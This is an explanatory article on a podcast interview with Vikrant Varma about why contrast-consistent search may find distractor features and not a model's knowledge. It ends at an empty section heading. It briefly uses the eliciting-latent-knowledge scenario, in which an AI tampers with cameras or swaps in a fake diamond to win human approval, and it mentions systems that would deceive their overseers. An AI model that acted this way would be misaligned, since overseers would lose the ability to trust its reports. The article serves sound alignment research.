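# Vikrant Varma on grokking and the case against contrast-consistent search

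## The interview and the method it questions

Vikrant Varma is a research engineer at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. On 25 April 2024 he was the guest on episode 29 of AXRP, a podcast on which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about the dangers of advanced AI and how to reduce them. They discussed two papers that Varma had co-written in 2023. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) criticises contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a language model's knowledge in its inner workings. It argues that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent there. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proposes an explanation for grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right.

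Varma came to this work from software engineering. He joined DeepMind around 2019 and was on its alignment team about a year later. He had no research experience, so he looked for projects that good, fast engineering would help most. By the time of the interview he was technical lead of the company's work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers the model's layers compute while processing a text) as a combination of a few items from a very large vocabulary. Researchers hope that each item matches a concept a person can recognise.

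Varma has since co-written *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method that rewards an AI agent for each step based on its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of its usefulness. This removes the incentive to cheat through plans that take several steps. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at spotting harmful requests, and that they were giving fundamental research on the technique a lower priority. That December, however, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented a new set of the company's sparse autoencoders for outside researchers.

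### A science of deep learning

Filan asked why anyone worried about AI should care about grokking, which as far as he knew had appeared only in toy settings. Varma's first reason was that grokking superficially resembles a frightening story in which a network behaves normally, then suddenly understands something and starts acting very differently. His second reason, which he discussed at length, was that grokking is a confusing fact about how neural networks learn, and explaining it might reveal something general about what training produces. He calls this kind of research "science of deep learning".

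Varma contrasted the science of deep learning with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network. An interpretability researcher takes one trained network and tries to identify the parts that do a particular job. Someone doing science of deep learning studies the training process, asking which programs a network is likely to end up running after a given kind of training on a given kind of data, and which one training tends to produce when several would work. Varma said that the distinction is a simplification and that he expects techniques from each field to help the other.

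The safety case for this research rests on how networks generalise. Two networks can give the same answers on every example their developers check but compute them in different ways, and so give different answers in a situation nobody tested. If researchers knew which ways of computing answers training tends to produce, they could predict something about how a network would behave in that situation. As Varma describes it, the work resembles natural science. Researchers propose a theory of some puzzling behaviour, derive predictions that could fail, and run experiments to test them.

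Varma also thinks that too few people do exploratory research, because a company can more easily justify work that steadily lowers a large model's error. Filan was not persuaded. He asked why, if the insights are valuable, safety researchers would be more patient than firms that could profit from them. Varma admitted that he was guessing, and suggested that exploratory research is harder to fund and that fewer people can do it well. He was also unsure about the risks of publishing. He doubted that this research would speed up AI capabilities much beyond what would happen anyway, but had some sympathy for the view that people should do it in secret.

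When Filan asked Varma what tied his projects together, he first said that an engineer without much research experience could do them. But the two papers also share a scientific question, which is what solution training finds when more than one would fit. In grokking, the possible solutions are internal mechanisms that fit the training data. In CCS, they are the great many classifiers that fit the training objective.

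### Knowledge that a model does not report

CCS is an early attempt at a problem that Varma introduced with a video camera. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the next frame of a video, and it becomes extremely good at this. It must then have some internal model of what is going on in front of the camera. The owner of the camera has little interest in frames, however, and wants to know whether the house is safe. Now an adversary tricks the camera into showing an ordinary scene. A sufficiently capable predictor will take the trick into account, since it needs to in order to get the next frame right, and the frame it predicts will look perfectly normal. The network has the crucial fact and its output leaves that fact out. (Varma was explicit that this assumes a superhuman predictor.)

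Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses, but that its outputs may not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem of getting at it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and they look just as good. Filan took the story as a metaphor for training AI on human approval in general, where a system could win approval for something that people would reject if they understood it.

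More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them against a system capable of plans that people cannot follow. The natural alternative is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases that people can label with confidence. But two quite different ways of answering fit those labels. One is to translate the model's own picture of events into human terms. The other is to report what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answer wherever people judge correctly, so the labels cannot distinguish them. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the first way gives the answer "no" and the second gives "yes". Labelling errors favour the second way, because it reproduces them and therefore fits the training data better.

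Christiano and colleagues showed only that nothing in the labels rules out the second kind of answer, not that training would produce it. That is already a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the answers. Varma (2024) said in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a short talk given a few months after the interview, that nobody has labels for the cases where the risk is highest. This makes unsupervised methods attractive, because they learn without any labels.

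### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A perfect method for reading a model's beliefs would give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. CCS searches the model's activations for something that behaves this way, in the hope that it is the model's belief.

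Contrast-consistent search starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, two copies of the text that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the answers might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the method uses no labels showing which is which.

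The researcher then runs both texts through the language model, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in a chosen layer. This gives a long list of numbers for each text. The method does not use the text the model would have generated next.

These lists differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A classifier could use that difference to separate them and learn nothing about cats. CCS therefore normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. If the word "Yes" shifts every "Yes" list by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the shift exactly, and the two groups no longer form separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, which they found less essential; Farquhar and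 colleagues divide by the standard deviation. Varma told Filan that it was quite unclear whether truth is all that remains after this step.

Next comes the probe, a small classifier that takes the normalised activations a(x) of a text x and returns a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · a(x) + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list θ, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only θ and b.

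Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two terms for each pair:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text meets this condition, so CCS adds a confidence loss to penalise it. The confidence loss is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for both texts, but that probe has a consistency loss of 1. Both losses are small only when one output is near 1 and the other is near 0. CCS averages the sum of the two losses over all the pairs and adjusts the probe to reduce it. Burns and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

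Take a probe that gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The outputs add up to 1.1, slightly too much, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, which makes the confidence loss 0.04 and the total 0.05. The probe has now offered two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": 0.9 directly, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by way of the "No" text. CCS averages them:

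½ × (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) = ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85

This is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes".

If the outputs are swapped, with 0.2 for the "Yes" text and 0.9 for the "No" text, the loss is again 0.05, but the averaged prediction falls to 0.15. A probe that gets every answer backwards therefore has the same training loss as one that gets every answer right. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "Yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the one with the higher accuracy, which uses the correct answers, but only to make that one choice. They also sketched a way to choose without the correct answers. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be a false statement. The group in which the probe puts that combined statement is then the false one. This works only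 if the model handles "and" correctly.

### What Burns and colleagues claimed

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes the answer it rates more probable. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had already trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Zero-shot prompting scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after a calibration that corrects for a model's general preference for one answer word. Guessing would score about 50%. An ordinary probe, trained with the correct answers, reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not recover.

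CCS's lead of four percentage points is modest, and it was behind on one of the five models. Burns and colleagues also made a more interesting claim, that CCS might keep working when a model's outputs go wrong. They put a string of absurd answers in front of the questions, including one that made Abraham Lincoln president in 1955. Most of the models were hardly affected. The exception was UnifiedQA, where calibrated zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues conceded that the strange prefix may have just confused the model, so the result doesn't establish that UnifiedQA was giving false answers while still representing the true ones internally.

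They also found that a probe trained on one task often worked on another. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, which suggested to them that models might represent truth in much the same way across subjects. Their work assumed that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. The accuracy figures fit that assumption but don't establish it, because the correct answer may have been the easiest consistent feature to find in these datasets.

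CCS appealed to alignment researchers because it used no human ratings. Training on ratings stops being informative once people can no longer judge the work, and a method without them has no such obvious limit. In a companion essay for these researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might even recover superhuman beliefs. Filan remembered telling a sceptical colleague, Scott Emmons, that CCS was "the best stuff since sliced bread", though he had not expected the exact method to succeed. He liked the general strategy, which left room for further constraints, such as requiring a probe that accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, to accept B as well.

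Varma and his colleagues were also "initially pretty optimistic". Then they looked for other features that would pass the same test, proved that the CCS loss does not distinguish those features from knowledge, and found probes that had learned them.

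## Why the loss fits features other than knowledge

The CCS loss rewards opposite and confident outputs, whether or not they relate to the question. Suppose a researcher adds an irrelevant word to the end of both texts in each contrast pair, "Shed" for half of the questions and "Banana" for the rest. One pair becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes. Shed" and "Are cats mammals? No. Shed". Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can ignore what each question asks, sort the questions by the added word, and still have a loss of zero.

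### The two theorems

Let h be 1 if a question's texts end in "Shed" and 0 if they end in "Banana". Theorem 1 is about a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text:

| Last word | "Yes" text (p⁺) | "No" text (p⁻) | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | 1 | 0 | ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 |
| Banana | 0 | 1 | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |

This probe answers "Yes" to every "Shed" question and "No" to every "Banana" question. Its consistency loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 for a "Shed" question and (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0 for a "Banana" question. The smaller output is 0 in both cases, so the confidence loss is also 0, and no probe can have a lower loss.

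The calculation uses nothing about h except that its value is always 0 or 1, so it works for any way of dividing the questions into two groups. As Filan put it to Varma, a probe could answer "Are cats mammals?" according to whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia. (Strictly, a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get close to zero loss.)

Theorem 2 extends the point to imperfect probes. Take any probe p and any classification g of the questions. Where the probe's answer already agrees with g, leave its outputs alone. Where it disagrees, replace both outputs:

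p′(x) = 1 − p(x)

The new probe classifies every question according to g and has the same loss as the old one.

In the earlier example, the probe gave 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Flipping the outputs gives 0.1 and 0.8. The averaged prediction becomes ½ × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the original confidence loss drops from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. The total loss is therefore lower for the wrong answer, at 0.02 instead of 0.05.

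This happens because the original confidence loss looks only for an output near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Fabien Roger, another researcher who examined CCS, had noticed the resulting downward bias. If a probe must give the same output k for every text, its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4. Nothing about the problem justifies a preference for 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues therefore made the confidence loss symmetric:

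symmetrised confidence loss = (the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻)²

In the example, those four numbers are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Flipping the outputs only changes their order. The smallest is 0.1 either way, so the total loss stays at 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues proved Theorem 2 for this version and used it in all their experiments. The criticism also applies to the original loss, because swapping a pair's two outputs reverses the answer without changing that loss.

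### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems establish that certain probes exist, but not that a linear function followed by a sigmoid can express them or that training would find them. They still rule out the argument, from the loss alone, that a probe with consistent and confident outputs must have found knowledge.

In a discussion post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that the case for CCS becomes "an empirical claim about inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency of training to reach one solution when others would fit equally well. For CCS, it could depend on the prompt, the language model and how the researcher optimises the probe, and there is no argument that any of these favours knowledge. With somewhat less confidence, they added that it is hard to trust inductive biases at all for finding latent knowledge.

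Filan offered a reason to expect a bias towards truth. Most of what a sentence conveys is its content, and tracking whether that content is true can help a model predict text, since a speaker who is wrong about cats may go on to say other false things. Varma agreed that truth might well be the most prominent feature of simple statements, assuming the model has beliefs of its own. He expected trouble when the model must also track what other people believe.

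### How a linear probe can detect the last word

Even the "Shed" probe looks impossible at first, because a probe that only detects "Shed" gives the same output to both halves of a pair. If that output is 1, the consistency loss is 1, the maximum. This puzzled Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent truth and who later wrote about the dispute in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024).

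To get a low loss, the probe must also respond to the answer. The table above has a 1 for "Yes. Shed" and "No. Banana", and a 0 for the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive-or (XOR) because the value is 1 only when exactly one of the conditions "the answer is No" and "the last word is Shed" is true.

No linear function of those two conditions can produce this pattern. Let n be 1 when the answer is "No" and s be 1 when the last word is "Shed", and suppose the score un + vs + c is positive exactly when the output should be 1. Then u + c and v + c must be positive, while c and u + v + c must be negative. Adding the first two gives u + v + 2c > 0, but adding the last two gives u + v + 2c < 0, a contradiction. So the probe can succeed only if the language model's activations already contain the exclusive-or as a separate feature.

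Rohin Shah, one of Varma's co-authors, replied to Marks that this had happened. Normalisation doesn't prevent it. Half of the "Yes" texts and half of the "No" texts have an exclusive-or of 1, so both groups average one half. Subtracting that average leaves the "Shed" and "Banana" texts as far apart as before.

Stronger normalisation is not an obvious remedy, because the feature that CCS is supposed to find is also an exclusive-or. Whether "the sentiment is negative" is true depends on the film review and the word "negative" together, so a step that removed every such combination would remove truth as well. Normalisation removes the answer word, so that word alone cannot give opposite outputs, and CCS is left to find combinations of the answer with some property of the question. Truth is one of these combinations, but CCS may find another instead.

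Marks accepted the logic but found it hard to believe that models compute useless exclusive-ors. One reason was capacity, since exclusive-or can combine ten features in about a thousand ways, and each extra feature doubles the number. Another was that probes often work on new kinds of text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect feature A on texts that never have feature B. On those texts, A and "A exclusive-or B" are identical, so the probe might learn an equal mixture of the two. On texts that do have B, the two always differ, so the probe should be right only half the time, but in practice probes often do much better.

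Marks ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. He took statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each, and trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" has no obvious use, yet in every case he tried, probes read exclusive-ors with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Probes could still read them after he normalised the statements with and without "not" separately, as CCS does with its two groups. Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

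Shah thought it was common for models to compute the exclusive-or of two features, but he did not say they do so for every pair. One commenter tested a different model on the sentiment of Amazon reviews and got above 90% on each feature separately, but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can get 75% by detecting "at least one of the two", which matches the exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. In Marks's data, the exclusive-or was also much less prominent than the two features it combines. When he ranked directions in the activations by how much the texts varied along them, "not" was first and "Alice" third, while their exclusive-or began to appear only from about the sixth. That helps explain how ordinary probes can still work on new text.

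Varma told Filan that he found this less confusing in terms of "entanglements". When the input contains an odd word and a claim that something is false, the model starts a computation that involves both. If the two added separate contributions to the activations, normalisation would remove the answer's contribution completely. But any interaction between them survives normalisation, so a probe can use it even if the model didn't compute an exclusive-or for any purpose.

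Filan pointed out that if computation in general entangles features, a network with random weights should entangle them too. Varma thought that plausible but had not checked. Marks had already run something close to this test. He shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties, and his probe for the exclusive-or then did no better than the 75% baseline. This suggests that training matters. But in a commenter's small random networks, a probe could read the exclusive-or only when the input repeated each feature many times. Language models often carry the same information in several places, so Marks's result doesn't settle where the entanglement comes from.

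### Would more consistency rules help?

Filan had hoped that further rules, such as the one about implication, would narrow the search. A probe that sorts by "Shed" and "Banana" would soon break that rule, because the last words are random. It would label A and the claim that A implies B as true, but label B as false whenever B ended in "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues also expected better methods to avoid such crude distractors.

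Varma and his co-authors did not expect the consistency rules to exclude a person's beliefs. A language model learns to predict text by people who disagree, and representing what different people think would help it do so. Varma gave the example of a factual question on which Republicans and Democrats differ. The model's activations might contain both the correct answer and the answer a Republican would give, and either could be more prominent, depending on the context. A sensible Republican's beliefs satisfy the rules for negation and implication as well as the truth does. Varma called this "a very fundamental indistinguishability problem". He was more pessimistic about stronger models, since they would simulate more people and other agents whose beliefs help predict the next word.

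The problem can arise even without a second person, because an intelligent system evaluating a claim may also consider what the world would be like if the claim were false. Suppose the system guarding the diamond believes that the diamond is safe. To check this, it might imagine a theft, with an empty vault, a tampered camera and a thief. In that imagined world, "the diamond is gone" is true, and so is everything that follows from it. This picture satisfies every consistency rule, even though it is wrong about the very claim the owner wants to check. Filan thought this came close to an impossibility proof, provided that the model really represents both its actual beliefs and the imagined world.

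Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like knowledge, so researchers could examine each in turn. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because predicting internet text makes it useful to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, and models can hold a great many features. In their discussion post, they added that even a short list would be hard to use if every candidate on it was plausible. They also doubted that a model's own beliefs would be consistent, because keeping probabilities coherent takes an enormous amount of computation. If that is right, stricter rules might exclude the model's own beliefs and keep those of a more consistent imaginary character.

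The direct evidence for the simulated-agents argument is weak. Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would pick up those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. This could be because the model was too weak, there was a bug or the hypothesis was false. Most of the team still thought the hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be true. Their probes did learn to predict the stated opinion of a character called Alice, but they conceded that these probes might only have detected whether two words in the text matched.

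A commenter on the discussion post raised a more basic objection. The main model in the experiments was Chinchilla, a base model, which DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The commenter argued that such a model consists entirely of simulated speakers and has no knowledge of its own to find. The nearest thing might be an average human opinion, perhaps about halfway through the layers, which later layers adjust to suit the speaker. Farquhar answered that the team cared mostly about agents built on language models. They had planned to study models that further training had made more like agents, but ran into the problems with CCS first. He accepted that this was a significant limitation of the experiments, but still expected agents to contain simulated knowledge. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't support CCS, because a probe that scores well on a model with no beliefs of its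 own has found something else.

### What might separate truth from simulated beliefs

In a poll, five of the paper's authors, including Varma, gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS would not directly help alignment strategies, and about 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not. Varma was more hopeful about combining consistency with some labels. Researchers would label the cases where they know the answer, train a probe, and look for its failures. When they found one, they would work on better labels for that kind of case, so the probe would seldom have to generalise far. He expected this to work "pretty well up to some point".

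Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained probes with labels on an easy task and without labels on a harder one, hoping the easy labels would steer the search away from irrelevant features. In one test, the model had to tell right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, while one solution in each pair, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, a different tense or a character's approval. The combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but no technique did well reliably. This suggests that a few easy labels may not be enough. It is a weaker test of Varma's related proposal, in which people keep adding labels where the probe goes wrong.

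Another approach is to look for a difference between how the network computes truth and how it computes someone's opinion. Varma mentioned two possibilities from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, both based on the idea that a model may need to work out what is true before it can work out what someone else believes. In that case, truth would appear in earlier layers, and the circuit that computes it (a circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs) might be shorter than one that goes on to compute an opinion. He also raised this approach in his talk, but told Filan that nobody yet had a candidate for such a difference. When Farquhar and colleagues tried different layers of Chinchilla, their probes predicted Alice's opinion in all of them. That doesn't refute the idea, because the prompt stated her opinion and the model hardly had to work it out.

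Farquhar and colleagues found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from other agents' knowledge. They said any of three things would substantially change their minds: a demonstration of this difference, an unsupervised loss with a strong argument that it picks out the model's own knowledge, or an objective test of whether that knowledge was among the features a method had found. Theories of rational agents define beliefs as whatever guides an agent's bets, but Filan noted that overseers can't use this standard test, because a system that wants to deceive them has no reason to bet honestly when they will use the result to decide what it may do.

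Varma also doubted that linear probes would keep working as models surpass people. One reason a model might store a concept in an easily readable form is that it must put the concept into words. If a model relied on a successor to the theory of relativity that no human had thought of, no human text would mention it, so the model would not need to make it easy to express. A more complicated probe might extract it, but Filan pointed out that the probe's results may reflect the probe more than the model.

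## What the probes picked up in experiments

Theorems 1 and 2 leave open whether training ever produces a probe for an irrelevant feature. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues changed the wording of ordinary prompts and checked what the new probes predicted.

Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They also used T5-11B, a smaller model that Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions.

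The team compared CCS with two standard techniques that don't use consistency. Both start by subtracting the normalised "No" activations from the normalised "Yes" activations, which leaves one list of differences for each question. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these lists vary most, and splits the questions by which side of zero they fall on. K-means sorts the lists into two clusters, keeping each list as close as possible to the average of its cluster. The team also used untrained probes with random weights as a lower baseline, and an ordinary probe trained on the correct answers as an upper baseline.

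Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed sets the probe's starting weights. Burns and colleagues had reported only the probe with the lowest loss, but Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 to see how reliable the method was. Like Burns and colleagues, they used the correct answers to decide which group to call "Yes", so a probe that has learned nothing useful scores about 50%.

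### Random words and stated opinions

In the first experiment, the unsupervised methods classified film reviews as positive or negative. All of them did well with the ordinary prompt. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and ground-truth accuracy (agreement with the correct answers) fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS results depended on the seed, and many probes identified the added word every time while others did little better than chance.

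A plot of Chinchilla's activations still showed the sentiment of the reviews, but the last word separated the texts more clearly. Filan found it strange that two nonsense words would affect a model so much. Varma answered that Chinchilla was a fairly weak base model. Internet text that suddenly contains a random word may well repeat it, he said, so the model starts "thinking about bananas" and loses track of the review.

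On another dataset, where the task is to identify a text's topic, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word. PCA and k-means found the correct answer despite "Banana" and "Shed", and CCS sometimes did. This exception fits the team's explanation, which allows the most prominent feature to be the correct answer.

The second experiment used an opinion instead of the word "Banana", which doesn't appear at the end of prompts in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The team followed the review with a sentence giving Alice's view, which they had picked at random, and the question "What do you think?" All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view but not the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes did not split by seed.

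Farquhar and colleagues explained in a footnote that the probes could recover Alice's opinion even if the model did not represent her as believing anything. In every contrast pair, one text ends with the word Alice used and the other ends with the opposite word. A probe that only checks whether a text's last word matches Alice's will give opposite, confident answers to the two texts, and its averaged prediction will be Alice's opinion.

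Varma also thought the probe might have learned which word the model was about to produce, since the prompt nudges the model to answer in Alice's voice. He told Filan that CCS would have to beat the model's own answers by a large margin before anyone could be confident that it finds something else, and he didn't think the original results had shown such a margin.

### An opinion that the model has to infer

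In the third experiment, the prompt no longer included Alice's answer to the question being asked. The task was to pick the topic of a text from two choices, and the prompt began with three worked examples. Alice answered correctly when the text was about an album, but she also chose "album" for a text about a large drinks company in Thailand. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always avoids the answer "company". The fourth text was the real question.

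Half of these questions were about companies. The team used only the other half to decide which group to call "Yes", so a probe that had learned Alice's habit would be right about most topics and wrong about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes did this. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer for companies, although the activations also formed separate clusters for company and non-company texts.

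This is the most interesting of the five experiments, because matching two words can't explain it, but also the least robust. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on companies with or without the anti-capitalist Alice. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, an open model with about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, most CCS probes were highly accurate and none came close to getting every company question wrong. Laurito and colleagues thought model size was the most likely reason, since Alice's bias was not prominent in Mistral's activations.

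Their results also include some evidence for CCS. When they asked Mistral the company questions directly, the biased examples cut its accuracy from 96% to 39%, but most of the CCS probes stayed accurate on the same questions. At least in this case, the probes were not just predicting the model's next word, and CCS worked as Burns and colleagues had hoped it would when a model's outputs are wrong.

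### Changing the instructions

The fourth experiment added no distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false. The plain prompt had no further instructions. A second version included instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and ignore popular myths, and a third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Chinchilla's probes did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially with PCA and k-means.

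Farquhar and colleagues argued that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for literal answers. Someone without the correct answers would also have no principled way to choose between the prompts. The differences between the prompts were less systematic on their other two models.

Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too noisy to support a conclusion and thought many of its questions ambiguous, so they switched to another set of true and false claims. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. A linear probe trained with the correct answers scored 81% with all three. The truth could therefore be linearly decoded about equally well with each prompt, but the wording affected how easily an unsupervised method found it.

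### Why the seeds disagree

Varma attributed the split in the first experiment to the CCS loss having many local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the probe's weights that no small adjustment improves, so training stops there. If the starting weights happen to be near the direction that separates "Banana" from "Shed", training produces a probe that distinguishes those words.

Varma supported this with an experiment from Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). Roger trained a CCS probe, then trained another at right angles to the first so that it could not use the same information. He repeated this until he had 20 probes, and accuracy fell only slightly over the series. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

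Yet removing one direction brought the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes down to chance. That direction runs from the average activation of the false texts to the average activation of the true ones. (Varma remembered Roger finding it with logistic regression, the usual kind of supervised probe, but Roger used the difference between the averages.) All the information about truth that a linear probe can use lies along that direction. CCS instead finds one of many other directions that overlap with it enough to classify most texts correctly.

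On some easy datasets, Roger found that random probes averaged 75% accuracy without training, after the usual choice of which group to call "Yes". One of the creators of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also asked whether the 20 directions sorted texts in roughly the same way, in which case he would count them as equivalent.

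Roger's results support Varma's explanation only in part. When Roger trained CCS ten times on a single dataset where it performed well, the probes pointed in roughly the same direction each time. The wide spread in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment may therefore come mostly from the distractor, which gives training a second good solution to settle on. But the distractor doesn't explain every probe. Filan noticed that many seemed to predict neither the last word nor the sentiment of the review. Varma said the team had looked at how these probes classified examples and could not work out what they had learned.

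Burns and colleagues trained many probes and kept the one with the lowest loss. Varma thought that the probes with the lowest loss in this experiment were the ones that had learned the distractor, so this rule would have selected the wrong probes. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as a problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well and needs no random starting point. This removes the dependence on the seed, but it does not help if the exact solution also picks out the distractor.

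### Why CCS and PCA agree

The fifth experiment compared the answers CCS and PCA gave to the same questions. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. In every case Farquhar and colleagues checked, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. This is odd if CCS works by exploiting the consistency of knowledge, since PCA ignores consistency.

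Scott Emmons, the colleague to whom Filan had recommended CCS, had already argued that the contrast pairs do most of the work. In the original results, PCA on the differences was about 97% as accurate as CCS. Emmons also had a mathematical explanation, which Filan put to Varma. Take any direction in the activations, and let X be the position of a "Yes" text along it and Y the position of the "No" text. PCA looks for the direction that makes the variance of X − Y as large as possible. Normalisation has already set the averages of X and Y to zero, so

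Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A pair at 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while a pair at 2 and 2 contributes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. By looking for the greatest variation, PCA rewards nearly the same things as the CCS loss.

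Varma had not come across the argument but found it plausible. It also helps explain why CCS so often finds the most prominent feature, since activations vary a lot along prominent features.

Farquhar and colleagues took the agreement between CCS and PCA as a sign that future unsupervised methods might have the same problems, even if they start from different ideas. But if Emmons is right, the two agree because they measure almost the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a method that measures something else.

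### How much the results support

The distractors worked less well on T5-FLAN-XXL. Its PCA and k-means probes often did not pick up "Banana" and "Shed", though some CCS probes still did, and the team had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes predicted it. Varma expected other instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract too. The assistants people use are instruction-tuned, so the Chinchilla results probably overstate how easily a stray word would mislead a probe on one of them.

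The team answered the charge that the experiments were artificial by arguing that a researcher may not know which distractors a dataset contains. For example, the questions might all begin with either "What" or "Why", and CCS could sort them by first word.

The team had originally wanted to build a deception detector to compare a model's knowledge with its output. The experiments support their later conclusion against CCS (over 95% confidence) much better than their conclusion against unsupervised consistency methods in general (70% confidence), which also depends on the argument about simulated agents. The team still thought contrast pairs could be useful for studying what models represent.

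### A partial repair

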